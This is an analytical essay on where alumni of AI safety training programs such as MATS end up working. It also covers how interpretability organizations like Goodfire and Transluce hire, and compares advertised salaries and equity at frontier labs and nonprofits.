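Around January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 80 percent of MATS's 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, and that about 98 percent were employed in some capacity. Eighty percent would be about 357 people, but Kidd added that some of them were independent researchers living on grants from Coefficient Giving or the Long-Term Future Fund. These grants often last only six months or a year, so those positions are not really permanent. Kidd also did not explain how MATS calculated the figure, or whether it covered all 446 fellows or only those MATS could trace.

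The 80 percent includes independent researchers, so it should be compared with the 2024 survey's combined figure of 78 percent, not with the 49 percent who had jobs or internships. If both figures are roughly right, the share of alumni in AI safety barely changed while the number of alumni nearly tripled. That would be impressive, because Kidd estimates that the field grows by only about 25 percent a year. But it would not show how alumni divided between jobs and grants, since the combined figure would be the same even if every independent researcher from 2024 had since joined Goodfire.

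For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine AI safety and governance fellowships. MATS was the largest, with 218 profiles. Fifteen of these people, or 6.9 percent, had done another fellowship after MATS, compared with 11.1 percent across all nine programs. Another 33 had done one before MATS.

Clay found it inefficient that more than a tenth of all fellows go on to a second program at the same level. One reader disagreed, arguing that a fellowship pays for a career change and that some people need six months for this instead of three. Either way, the MATS figure suggests that few of its alumni spend years moving from program to program, as someone might if nobody would hire them. The figure may be a little too low, because the profiles include current participants, who haven't had time to go on to anything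 else, and because people often leave less competitive programs off their profiles.

Clay also estimated that about 80 percent of the alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. When a reader was surprised at how high the estimate was, Clay noted that it was similar to Kidd's figure. However, it is only weak support for that figure. A third of the profiles belong to people from MATS, so the two figures partly describe the same group. Clay could only find people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. Clay also had no formal definition of working in AI safety, used AI tools to extract the data, judged the cases by eye, and warned that the results were only a rough indication.

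One reader of Clay's post thought the critical question was how many alumni worked at frontier labs, and in which roles. Clay estimated that 4.5 percent did, or around 30 of the 647, not counting people who were explicitly on the labs' safety teams. The estimate covers all nine fellowships, several of which train people for policy work, so the share among MATS alumni could easily be different.

### Two smaller sources

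Employers are easier to identify in MATS's follow-up of its spring 2024 extension, although it covers only 18 of that cohort's 36 participants. Six were independent researchers, four were doing doctorates, three had no paid position, and one had cofounded Decode Research. MATS gives two figures for the share working at technical safety organizations: 6 percent in its summary, which would be one person, and about 17 percent further down, which would be three. One person had joined a frontier lab in a technical role outside safety.

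On either figure, more of these people were working independently than had jobs at safety organizations. Only one is known to have gone to a new interpretability organization, Decode, which that person founded. People who had taken the extension may have been more inclined than other alumni to keep doing their own research. Still, these results are a useful check on the claim that 80 percent go on to permanent jobs, because 11 of the 18 worked full-time on AI safety, including some without an employer.

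A later survey of MATS alumni, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. The only detailed account of it is in the same analysis of MATS fellow selection that reported on the program's coding test. That analysis is hard to use because it names no author or publisher, though it draws on internal application data and so probably comes from someone with access to the program's records.

It is also inconsistent. In its table, all 11 respondents from the summer 2024 cohort worked at an AI safety organization and 91 percent of them worked at a frontier lab, so ten people appear in both columns. Across the cohorts, the table puts between 83 and 100 percent of respondents at safety organizations, while the summary gives 50 to "80%+". According to the summary, respondents credited connections and a stronger résumé more often than skills, but skills come first in the table. The columns may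 record something other than a person's current employer. Without an explanation of what they record, they are no basis for estimating how many alumni went to labs or to new organizations.

### Who wrote the review of open problems

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Sharkey and colleagues published in January 2025, also shows where some interpretability researchers worked at the time, because it lists its 29 authors' employers. Ten were at new interpretability organizations (six at Apollo and one each at Decode, Leap, Timaeus and Goodfire). Nine were at universities and five at frontier labs (three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind). The other five were at EleutherAI, FAR.AI, MATS, METR and Pr(AI)²R, a small research group.

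New organizations therefore supplied twice as many authors as the labs. But six of those ten authors came from Apollo, which compiled the review for the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences and naturally used its own staff. The other new organizations supplied four authors, fewer than either the labs or the universities.

The ten authors from new organizations moved around a good deal in the following two years:

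| Author | January 2025 | Last known position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Sharkey | Apollo | Goodfire |
| Lucius Bushnaq | Apollo | Goodfire |
| Stefan Heimersheim | Apollo | Google DeepMind, after FAR.AI |
| Bilal Chughtai | Apollo | Google DeepMind |
| Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill | Apollo | Unclear |
| Alejandro Ortega | Apollo | Unclear |
| Joseph Bloom | Decode | UK AI Security Institute |
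| Jessica Rumbelow | Leap | Leap |
| Jesse Hoogland | Timaeus | Resolution |
| Tom McGrath | Goodfire | Goodfire |

Only Rumbelow and McGrath appear to still be at the same organizations, and Rumbelow's company has since turned to scientific discovery. Two of the ten went to a frontier lab and one to a government institute. Hoogland and his colleagues instead joined others in founding a larger organization. So people who worked at these organizations in 2025 often moved on, though Apollo's decision to concentrate on evals explains many of the moves.

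The table leaves out the other 19 authors, so it shows who left the new organizations but not who joined them. At least one of those authors, Daniel Murfet, did join, moving from Melbourne to Timaeus and then to Resolution. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy have stayed at Google DeepMind.

These authors are not representative of people who complete a training program. Sharkey invited them, or their colleagues suggested them, because they already had something to say about the field's unsolved problems. Some are professors with their own research groups, such as Max Tegmark at MIT and David Bau at Northeastern University. Sharkey, Nanda and Conmy train MATS fellows. Those who had been fellows include Joseph Miller, whose listed affiliation was MATS, and Hoogland, Rumbelow and Bloom, who all founded organizations. The list omits Pearce, who finished the program and was hired, and is unlikely to include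 people who finished it and found no job.

### The objection that programs train people for frontier labs

Some critics think training programs mostly benefit the companies whose products they are supposed to make safe. In May 2023, MATS responded to several versions of this criticism, including the charge that such programs bring people into AI who go on to make it more powerful.

MATS argued that most of its participants would have worked in AI anyway. The typical participant was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10 percent of participants were undergraduates. MATS also tried to discourage people who mainly wanted a career in industry by advertising largely through AI safety groups, asking applicants about difficult questions in the field, and paying much less than an internship at a technology company.

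In its reply, MATS also estimated that one additional typical participant working on safety would offset 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities research had little impact and safety had more easy problems left to solve. By this estimate, a cohort that produced five capabilities researchers, which MATS considered very unlikely, would lose the equivalent of at most one safety researcher, far less than the benefit from the rest of the cohort.

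The 5-to-1 ratio is based on "typical" capabilities work, which alumni of a selective program may not end up doing. MATS gave image generation as an example of the harmless work most capabilities researchers do. In the 2024 survey, MATS described three alumni who had chosen the capabilities category, two of whom it left out of the percentages because they had answered late. One worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, which carries out the first and largest stage of training a model, another combined pretraining with alignment, and the third was at a startup incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety. If someone on a frontier lab's pretraining team speeds up AI as much as one safety researcher helps to make it safe, the ratio no longer applies, and each such person cancels out one of the program's successes.

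Counting the late respondents, only 3 of 74 people (about 4 percent) are known to have chosen capabilities work. People who had moved into such work may have been reluctant to tell an AI safety program about it, so the real share could be higher. But it would have to be much higher for the programs to have done more harm than good by this measure.

A more radical version of the objection, which also covers the labs' safety teams, came up in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), an essay in which Kidd calls for more new organizations. According to the essay, applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, while the number of people working in AI safety research grew by a factor of 1.25. At those rates, there would be almost six times as many applicants for about twice as many positions after three years. Kidd thinks founders are one of the main things the field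 lacks, because they can create the missing jobs.

One commenter replied that anyone who merely wants the field to grow can send people to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can hire plenty of them. The commenter thought this was already happening and doing damage. They argued that safety researchers at the labs have made little difference to how safe the models are, and that many have come under pressure to understate the danger. The commenter also thought that the labs influence whom the program selects. Because the labs have the most money and the most sought-after jobs, a program that wants its alumni to find work will select people for machine learning skill, even if they have little understanding of why AI might be dangerous.

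Kidd agreed that more and more MATS mentors care mainly about a fellow's ability to carry out research, not their knowledge of AI safety strategy, but he considered this an advantage. He rejected the claim that half the participants could not explain the main risk. He also said that Anthropic's safety work was not worthless. He wanted more of it, and more nonprofits that audit models and do research, because he thought companies would adopt safety measures more readily if researchers made them cheaper. As for founders, he knew of about 150 organizations that promote AI safety and only two startups from the same community that sell training material to the labs. The critic expected many more such startups within a year or two, and offered to bet on it.

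Much of this disagreement is about whether safety work at a lab does any good, which an alumni survey can't resolve. One respondent in 2024 was about to interrupt a doctorate to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, hoping to do useful alignment research and build up experience and savings. The critic would count this move as a loss, although MATS would count it as a success. A survey could show how common such moves are if it separated the labs from other employers. In 2024, MATS said it was researching where each of its alumni had ended up and would publish the results separately.

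From the beginning, MATS expected new organizations to provide some of the jobs for researchers. In 2023 it named three groups started by alumni that would take on other researchers: Leap, Apollo, and a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety nonprofit. Leap and Apollo have provided fewer lasting interpretability jobs than MATS might have hoped, because Leap changed its business and Apollo gave up its interpretability team.

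## How the new organizations choose whom to hire

The new organizations publish job advertisements but say little about how they choose between applicants. The most detailed evidence comes from two MATS reports, each based on interviews with employers across AI safety about the people they needed. MATS has a stake in the findings because it supplies such people, and both reports end by asking for donations. Neither report has separate results for interpretability.

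### Three types of researcher

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a screen name), Jones and colleagues at MATS held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and others. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which they published in May, sorts researchers into three types.

Connectors link theory to experiments and open new lines of work. Evan Hubinger, who mentored the founders of Apollo and Timaeus, is one example of a Connector. Iterators run experiments quickly and let each result guide the next, as Neel Nanda does. Amplifiers understand the research but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating. Few experienced researchers fit only one type.

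| Type of employer or work | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Small organizations rarely wanted another Connector because most had formed around one person's idea and needed people to test it. Simplex's founders, for example, already had their theory. As organizations approached 20 people, they began to need managers.

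One reader objected that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. yams replied that the team had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organizations. This is a serious gap for interpretability, where people like Jesse Hoogland and Paul Riechers started their own organizations.

Another reader, from Anthropic's interpretability team, disagreed about frontier labs. That team considered a management role its most important opening, and said one of its main papers on sparse autoencoders would have been impossible without research engineers. yams answered that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators, so a team can need a manager most urgently and still need many more Iterators.

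MATS decided to favor Iterators in admissions because they were easier to identify, train and place. Employers' preferences in 2024 therefore influenced whom they could later hire from the program.

For the second study, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS reported that employers still mainly wanted Iterators, but that most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. They also wanted more Amplifiers.

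AI was already changing what employers expected of engineers. Experienced engineers could spot and fix badly designed AI-written code, but junior engineers often accepted it, and someone had to rewrite it later. Employers expected to need fewer junior people for purely technical work within two to five years.

These are forecasts, and MATS describes the study as a summary of impressions. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS said it had not formally checked. It thought that the three types were still useful but that labs now wanted Iterators with unusually good judgment about what to study.

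### Why a mentor's word counts for so much

According to the 2025 study, AI safety has many talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, and more funding does not immediately change that. A new employee who needs constant help takes time from the rest of the team, so employers look for people who can already work with little supervision.

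Some evidence from outside MATS suggests that experienced people are scarce. Irwin (2026) reported in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills to audit AI companies as strictly as some lawmakers want. Auditing is a different job from interpretability research, but Apollo and Transluce both recruit for work similar to auditing.

It is hard to tell from an application whether someone can work alone. A paper with five authors may not show who chose the question or who got the project moving again when it stalled. Employers told MATS that they learned far more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague who had, than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

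The advantage can be large. Suppose 20 out of 100 applicants can work independently. An interviewer correctly passes 80 percent of those 20, but also passes 30 percent of the other 80. The share of successful applicants who can work independently is then

16 / (16 + 24) = 40%

Now suppose a mentor who has worked with all 100 also passes 80 percent of the independent ones, but only 5 percent of the others. The share becomes

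16 / (16 + 4) = 80%

To use invented numbers, if a reference lowers the risk of a bad hire from 60 to 20 percent, an employer with little time for supervision might insist on one.

A fellowship can give an employer direct experience of a candidate if the mentor works there. Otherwise, the mentor can act as a reference. MATS pays its fellows' stipends, so an employer mainly risks the mentor's time. Some employers host fellows themselves. Goodfire has its own fellowship. When recruiting for a cohort starting in January 2026, Owain Evans, who runs the safety nonprofit Truthful AI, wrote that the nonprofit expected to give full-time positions to some fellows working in its offices.

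References help only if the employer knows the referee's standards. One complaint in the 2025 study was that "every professor says their students are brilliant." Employers suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's speed, communication, independence and research taste (the ability to pick promising questions).

Employers also complained that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. MATS's extension of 6 to 12 months should help, because a mentor can gradually supervise less and see how the researcher does.

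Some employers nevertheless proposed four-week trials, meant only for hiring and with little expectation of finished research. These would let an organization assess four to five times as many people and learn whether each candidate fits its team. But if three months is too short to judge independence, four weeks is too. A short trial makes more sense as a first filter, or for jobs with close supervision.

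Frontier labs have another reason to prefer people they know. Some of their safety jobs involve building new methods into products without making the model worse at something else, and the labs usually give these jobs to their own engineers, who already know the code. Fellows have a better chance at the labs' research jobs, particularly if they have specific expertise.

### How Lee Sharkey chooses fellows

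Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq work at Goodfire but select and supervise fellows at MATS. On the page for their stream, MATS lists what they look for:

- earlier work in mechanistic interpretability, such as a paper or small public project, or very similar work in a field like computational neuroscience (they may waive this for exceptional applicants)
- hypotheses of the applicant's own, and experiments that could have proved them wrong
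- mathematics beyond the basics, for example information theory, statistics or the singular learning theory used at Timaeus
- strong engineering, including large codebases, training on several graphics processors and, increasingly, programming with AI agents
- hands-on experience with methods such as sparse autoencoders, and an awareness of how they fail
- a considered view of how the research would reduce risk, with the ability to argue against it
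- a record of finishing things
- clear writing for people outside the field
- the ability to work for days without supervision, combined with the sense to ask for help early when stuck

Someone with all of these qualities would already be a strong job candidate, which fits MATS's approach to admissions. In the 2024 study, yams and colleagues wrote that most of the necessary skills take years to develop, so the program does better to choose people who are "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from scratch. On this view, MATS helps employers at least as much by identifying good researchers as by teaching them.

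In what appears to be an older version of the page, Sharkey listed only five broad qualities: a scientific background, mathematics, engineering, knowledge of safety research and conscientiousness. MATS quotes him there as saying that the list was not a score sheet. He had chosen people with different strengths for the previous cohort, some outstanding in one respect and others good at everything, and thought this had worked well. So applicants probably don't need to meet all nine current criteria. The added criteria suggest that he now puts more weight on independence and on working with AI, as the employers in the 2025 study did, but he may just be describing his standards more fully.

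Sharkey and each fellow talk until they agree on a project, because in his experience people do better research when they want to work on the question. These conversations also let him see how a fellow chooses a question, which a coding test or an interview would hardly reveal.

Goodfire benefits from its researchers' work with fellows even if it never hires them. For example, people at MATS contributed to the 2026 paper on parameter decomposition. If Goodfire does want to hire a fellow, two of its researchers have already worked with that person for months. Michael Pearce is the only clear case of a former Sharkey fellow who now works at Goodfire.

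### Eight authors of one paper

Pearce, Sharkey, Nanda and Joseph Bloom all contributed to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines whether a large enough sparse autoencoder would produce a single, complete list of features that cannot be split any further.

The researchers trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, an old language model from OpenAI, with between 768 and 98,304 features each. They then compared features from a larger autoencoder with those from a smaller one. If u and v are the directions of two features, their similarity is

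(u · v) / (‖u‖‖v‖)

which equals 1 when they point the same way. When a feature from the larger autoencoder had no counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7, adding it to the smaller one usually improved the reconstruction of the model's activity. The smaller autoencoder had therefore missed something. Adding a feature that did have a close counterpart usually made the reconstruction worse, because the autoencoder now counted the same information twice.

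Larger autoencoders had a different problem. Training rewards them for using few features at a time, so they may learn one feature for "blue square" instead of separate features for "blue" and "square". To test for this, the researchers used meta-SAEs, the method Pearce also worked on at MATS, to break down 49,152 features into combinations of 2,304 simpler parts, with about four parts per feature. They then gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature out of five. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

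The parts accounted for only about 55 percent of the variation in the features, and the team studied only two language models. Still, the results are good evidence that training bigger autoencoders is not enough. The team recommends trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

The paper's author list is relevant to hiring because it includes two former fellows and their mentors. Pearce had been Sharkey's fellow in the summer of 2024, and Bloom had been Nanda's earlier that year. By the time of the paper, Bloom was at Decode Research with another author, Curt Tigges, and Sharkey was at Apollo. The other three authors were Patrick Leask and Noura Al Moubayed of Durham University and Bart Bussmann, who was independent. Pearce and Sharkey later became colleagues at Goodfire.

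The paper lists Pearce as independent too, so counting affiliations on papers would understate the part that training programs play.

Sharkey had also had more than one chance to judge Pearce's work. ML Anthology lists six papers by Sharkey, and Pearce coauthored three of them, one as first author. An employer could have asked Sharkey about Pearce's work on several projects, and could have asked either Sharkey or Nanda about Bloom. It is not known whether any employer did.

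### Transluce and its academic founders

Transluce recruited its staff somewhat differently. Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched it in October 2024 as a nonprofit that would use AI to explain other AI systems. Steinhardt is a professor at Berkeley who did a doctorate at Stanford and worked at OpenAI, according to a biography from SCAI (2025), an AI conference in Singapore. Schwettmann is a research scientist at MIT, where she did a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences.

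The backgrounds of three other researchers are public. Neil Chowdhury worked on safety at OpenAI. Daniel Johnson studied for a doctorate at the University of Toronto, according to Johnson's personal website. In December 2024, Johnson announced a move from Google DeepMind to Transluce, describing it as a chance to build open technology for understanding AI (Johnson, 2024). Aryaman Arora is a doctoral student at Stanford who works part-time at Transluce.

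Of these five people, four had a doctorate or had worked toward one, and three had been at a frontier lab. None of their biographies mentions MATS or a similar program. An undated listing on the job site Built In SF says Transluce has 20 employees, so five people are too few to show how common these backgrounds are across the whole staff.

In an appeal for donations, Transluce says its technical staff includes former startup founders, Google DeepMind research scientists and International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalists, and that it regularly competes with the top labs for people and wins. Johnson's move supports this, though an organization asking for money would naturally emphasize its successes.

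Transluce may rely on personal contacts as much as Goodfire does, but through universities rather than MATS. A doctoral adviser sees a student's work for years, so the complaint about three-month fellowships doesn't apply. In the same appeal, Transluce describes Schwettmann as a respected mentor at MIT who can attract talented people. A professor who founds a company or nonprofit brings years of such contacts.

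Transluce has also recruited more widely through *3b1b Talent*, a jobs page run by the popular mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, where viewers can apply. They can find the page without knowing anyone in AI safety. Grant Sanderson, who runs the channel, notes there that the people best suited to this kind of research usually end up at the labs.

Transluce also mentors a MATS stream, in which fellows get more than two hours a week of individual meetings, but it looks for different people than Sharkey does. It wants experienced software engineers or talented researchers who can start work quickly, and MATS lists machine-learning experience as a bonus. The difference makes sense because one of Transluce's tools is an AI assistant that translates another model's internal activity into a short list of concepts and uses them to answer questions about the model's behavior. Building such a system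 takes a great deal of engineering. Transluce seems to set a higher bar for employees, since it asks for experience in fine-tuning language models (training them further for a particular purpose) in its *Research Engineer* advertisement.

Transluce, which had about 20 people, was also advertising for a vice president of engineering and someone to handle hiring, finance and internal systems. The 2024 study found that organizations start to need Amplifiers at that size.

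### Candidates without a known mentor

Employers who rely on personal contacts miss some good candidates. MATS reports that the shortage of supervisors keeps promising people out of the field, but it has no estimate of how many. In the invented example, 16 of the 40 people who passed the interview, or 40 percent, could work independently. An employer who considers a 40 percent chance too low will turn all 16 away unless someone can vouch for them.

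Employers are unlikely to notice when they turn down a good applicant, because they rarely learn what that person would have achieved. They do notice a bad hire, since they have to deal with the consequences. This gives them a much stronger reason to avoid bad hires than to look for people they have missed.

Programs like MATS reduce the problem, since anyone can apply and a successful applicant gets a mentor whom employers know. But MATS admits only about 5 percent of applicants, and mentors such as Sharkey prefer people who have already done some interpretability. A newcomer without contacts therefore still has to impress a stranger, but when applying to the program instead of for a job. The proposed standard mentor evaluations would make MATS fellows easier to hire, but might put people outside such programs at an even greater disadvantage.

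Work trials would probably help outsiders more, because an employer could collect its own evidence about someone nobody knows. The trials would have to be paid, and even then someone with a job or a family could find it hard to get away for four weeks. Public work, such as Jessica Rumbelow's research on glitch tokens or Bloom's software, can also lead to a job. But Rumbelow and Bloom also had mentors at MATS, so their careers don't show how much public work helps someone without a reference.

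People with unfamiliar ideas may have the most trouble getting hired. Mentors can vouch for someone's work only if they understand it, and most small organizations already have an idea they want their staff to pursue. When Riechers and Adam Shai turned to AI safety in 2023, hardly anyone in the field could have judged their plan, and they had to found Simplex to carry it out.

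## Pay at the new organizations and at frontier labs

In 2026, employers advertised interpretability research jobs with salaries from $80,000 to $850,000 a year, and several also offered equity (shares or options to buy them). Most fellows earn much less before they take these jobs.

MATS paid fellows about $1,250 a week before it raised the stipend to $1,600 a week for winter 2027. At a yearly rate, that is an increase from about $65,000 to $83,200, not counting free housing and meals. A fellow who stayed for 10 to 12 weeks at the old rate received only about $12,500 to $15,000. In the summer of 2023, MATS paid $4,800 a month, or $57,600 at a yearly rate.

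Independent researchers' incomes depend on their grants. Joseph Bloom's $50,000 for six months in 2023 was a rate of $100,000 a year, but people on grants usually have to arrange their own health insurance and save for their own retirement. Timaeus gives an idea of what this costs, since it pays contractors 30 percent more than employees to make up for the missing benefits. On that basis, Bloom's grant was worth about as much as a salary of

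$100,000 / 1.3 ≈ $77,000

and less if he also had to pay for computing.

### Advertised salaries

Anthropic, OpenAI, Goodfire, Transluce and Timaeus have all advertised research jobs that involve interpretability. The latest pay range for Anthropic comes from its listing *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, and the one for OpenAI comes from *Careers at OpenAI*, a page on the job board of a16z, an OpenAI investor. Apollo no longer has an interpretability team, so its closest match is a job on keeping AI systems under control, which the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed as *Research Scientist, Control*.

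| Employer and job | Date | San Francisco area | London | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, interpretability research scientist | May 2026 | $350,000–$850,000 | – | Yes |
| OpenAI, alignment interpretability researcher | August 2026 | $295,000–$500,000 | – | Yes, judging by a similar job |
| Transluce, interpretability research engineer | June 2026 | $250,000–$500,000 | – | None (nonprofit) |
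| Goodfire, research scientist | Before February 2026 | $200,000–$400,000 | – | Yes |
| Goodfire, research scientist | November 2026 | – | £150,000–£300,000 | Not mentioned |
| Apollo, control research scientist | September 2026 | $204,000–$385,000 | £136,000–£258,000 | Yes, according to its careers page |
| Timaeus, research scientist or engineer | April 2026 | $80,000–$200,000, depending on location | Same range | None (nonprofit) |

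In January 2026, Anthropic offered $315,000 to $560,000 for the same job, plus equity and possibly a bonus. By late May, the minimum had risen 11 percent and the maximum 52 percent. Anthropic had also changed "base compensation" to "compensation" in the advertisement, so the later range might include more than base pay, although Anthropic still calls it an annual salary.

Few people can expect to earn near the top of that range. In September, Anthropic was hiring a manager for its interpretability researchers at $350,000 to $500,000, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, so even a manager could earn far less than the most Anthropic might pay a scientist.

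OpenAI's figures are less certain. Simplify's *Researcher*, a page on another job site, lists $380,000 to $500,000 for an interpretability job at OpenAI, possibly from an earlier advertisement. OpenAI offers equity and $295,000 to $500,000, the same range as in the table, for a related job in alignment research. It was still recruiting for the interpretability job on December 4.

The minimum salary matters more to someone just out of a training program. In *Research Scientist / Research Engineer*, a 2026 advertisement for a group of early-career recruits, OpenAI offered a single salary of $295,000, plus equity and bonuses. Goodfire's minimum of $200,000 is about a third lower, but about three times the yearly rate of the old MATS stipend. Goodfire also asks for at least two years of relevant experience, which some fellows don't have. Timaeus's minimum is below the new stipend, but its employees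 also get benefits.

A more experienced researcher might earn as much at Goodfire as at a lab. Goodfire's range overlaps with OpenAI's between $295,000 and $400,000, and with Anthropic's between $350,000 and $400,000. Goodfire's salaries may also have risen since it posted the advertisement, which mentions only $57 million in funding and so predates the $150 million round. A later Goodfire advertisement, *Forward Deployed Research Scientist, Life Sciences*, has a higher minimum ($220,000) but a lower maximum ($315,000). That job involves working directly with customers, so its pay is weak evidence of whether other researchers got a raise.

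Goodfire appears to pay about the same in London as in San Francisco. Apollo Research's October 2025 job advertisement, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, uses an exchange rate of about $1.35 to the pound. At that rate, Goodfire's London range is $202,500 to $405,000, almost exactly its older San Francisco range. Apollo pays about 10 percent less in London than in San Francisco.

Apollo has raised its offers since it became a company. In 2023 its founders admitted to paying below competitive rates. The October 2025 advertisement, from when Apollo was still a nonprofit, offered £100,000 to £200,000 in London and listed no equity. In May 2026, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, a job researching scheming offered the same salary range plus equity. By September the control job paid up to £258,000. Apollo Research's *We're hiring* now offers "competitive salary and equity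 packages", and Apollo Research's *AI Security Researcher*, an advertisement from the autumn, says Apollo wants to "meaningfully raise salaries soon". These are different jobs, so some of the increase may reflect the work involved.

Timaeus has also raised its pay, from a lower level. It offered $70,000 to $140,000 in early 2025. In January 2026, it advertised contract work at $50 to $100 an hour, which it based on salaries of $80,000 to $160,000 plus about 30 percent. The $200,000 maximum in April includes a 25 percent bonus for people who work at its hubs in Berkeley, London or Melbourne. Since $160,000 plus 25 percent is $200,000, the maximum before the bonus had probably not changed since January.

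The salaries are low partly because Timaeus had little money. Its 2025 budget was about $2.5 million for as many as twelve staff, or roughly $208,000 per person to cover everything, including computing and travel. Timaeus also hires remote workers, and $80,000 buys more in many places than in San Francisco. The April advertisement appeared two months before Timaeus's founders helped start Resolution, whose much larger grant may allow better pay.

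### Ryan Kidd's estimates and the "nonprofit tax"

Around January 2026, Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that he thought a junior software engineer at a frontier lab could expect to make about $350,000. He recalled that a new recruit had typically got around $370,000 a couple of years earlier. He would bet that people at mid-level and above made more than $1 million, even on safety teams, but said he had no private data.

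His estimate for juniors fits the advertised salaries reasonably well, though he did not say whether it included equity. His claim that many mid-level researchers make over $1 million is harder to check. Anthropic's advertised salaries stop at $850,000, so if he is right, a large part of their pay presumably comes from equity.

Kidd thinks researchers pay a "nonprofit tax" but not a "safety tax", because labs pay safety researchers the same rates as other staff, while nonprofits have less money and no equity to offer. He estimated that FAR.AI paid research scientists about $100,000 to $170,000, though it might have raised this since, and that METR paid more than $300,000 for most jobs. METR says only that its base salaries are competitive with those at top labs. It also matches employees' retirement savings up to 8 percent of salary, or up to $24,000 a year on a $300,000 salary.

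The tax varies by organization. Transluce is a nonprofit, but its maximum equals OpenAI's, and both ends of its range are higher than Goodfire's. Transluce's *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* listing offers the same salaries for more general research jobs. Timaeus, also a nonprofit, has a maximum below Transluce's minimum. Besides money, a likely reason for the difference is whom they recruit. Transluce looks in San Francisco for people who can train large models, whom the labs also want. Timaeus wants many mathematicians and physicists, whose main alternative is often a university career.

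No salary range appears to be public for researchers at Simplex, Leap or Decode, and tax filings are unlikely to show what they earn. American nonprofits have to report what they pay their officers and best-paid employees, but Simplex's staff work for Astera, and Decode collects donations through a fiscal sponsor. Any figures would therefore be in another organization's filing, probably mixed with those of people who do unrelated work. Leap, a private company, does not have to file such a report.

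### What equity adds

Employers rarely advertise how much equity they offer. California requires most of them to state a salary range, but not the size of any share grant. As a result, much of the difference in pay between Goodfire and the labs is hidden from applicants until they receive an offer.

To see how much equity might matter, suppose a researcher joins Goodfire and receives 0.10 percent of it at a time when the whole company is worth $200 million. Both numbers are invented. On paper, the stake is worth

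0.10% × $200 million = $200,000

Goodfire then raises $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, as it did in February 2026. If that valuation includes the new money, the new investors own 150/1,250 of the company, or 12 percent, and everyone else's share shrinks by 12 percent. The researcher's stake is now worth

0.10% × 0.88 × $1.25 billion = $1.1 million

It is unclear whether the valuation includes the new money. If it does not, the company was worth $1.4 billion after the round, the new investors own about 10.7 percent, and the stake is worth $1.25 million. In either case, the stake could be somewhat smaller, because companies often create extra shares for future employees when they raise money.

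The researcher can't spend any of this yet. Startups usually grant options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price fixed when they joined. If buying the whole stake cost $50,000, the gain in the first case would be $1.05 million before tax. Employees tend to earn their options gradually over four years, so someone who left after 18 months would typically keep only three eighths of them. That is a drawback in a field where people change jobs so often.

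Investors usually also have a right to get their money back before employees receive anything. Goodfire has raised $207 million, so if it sold for $200 million, the investors could take the entire price and leave the researcher with nothing, even though the company was worth the same amount when the researcher joined.

A sale at $5 billion, roughly the price OpenAI reportedly considered, would raise the stake's value to about $4.4 million before these deductions. But Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, and an employee with 0.10 percent has practically no say in whether the company is sold. Unless it is sold, goes public or arranges for employees to sell some shares, the employee may never be able to turn the stake into cash.

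Lab equity is less likely to multiply in value but much easier to sell. OpenAI's shares have buyers: according to Simplify, its staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 and another $7 billion in August 2026. The August sale would average $875,000 per person across the 8,000 people OpenAI plans to employ by the end of the year. Early employees presumably sold much more than recent ones, so this average doesn't indicate what a new recruit would get.

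Simplify puts OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion and Anthropic's at $965 billion. For a share grant at OpenAI to become 5.5 times as valuable, as the stake in the example did, OpenAI would have to be worth about $4.7 trillion, or more if it issued new shares.

Over four years, a researcher who took OpenAI's early-career offer would earn $380,000 more in salary than one who joined Goodfire at its minimum salary. The Goodfire stake would not cover that difference at its original value of $200,000, but at $1.1 million it would cover it almost three times over. OpenAI also offers equity, in an amount it does not advertise, so either choice could pay better, though OpenAI's offer is much safer.

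A researcher at a nonprofit such as Transluce doesn't take on the risk of an equity stake or get its chance of a windfall. Higher salaries can partly make up for the lost chance, and Transluce's are higher than those in Goodfire's older San Francisco advertisement. If the researcher in the example had earned $50,000 a year more at Transluce, the two offers would have been equal over four years at the stake's original value. The extra salary would still have been safer, because it arrives every month and the stake might never pay anything.

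### Did pay decide where people worked?

The best evidence of how much pay affects people's choices would be the offers they turned down, but these are almost never public. Hardly anyone whose career is known has named money as a reason for choosing a job. The clearest exception is the respondent to MATS's 2024 survey who was about to join Anthropic and listed savings as a reason, but only after useful research and experience. The respondent who found short-term grants too stressful seems to have minded the insecurity more than the amount.

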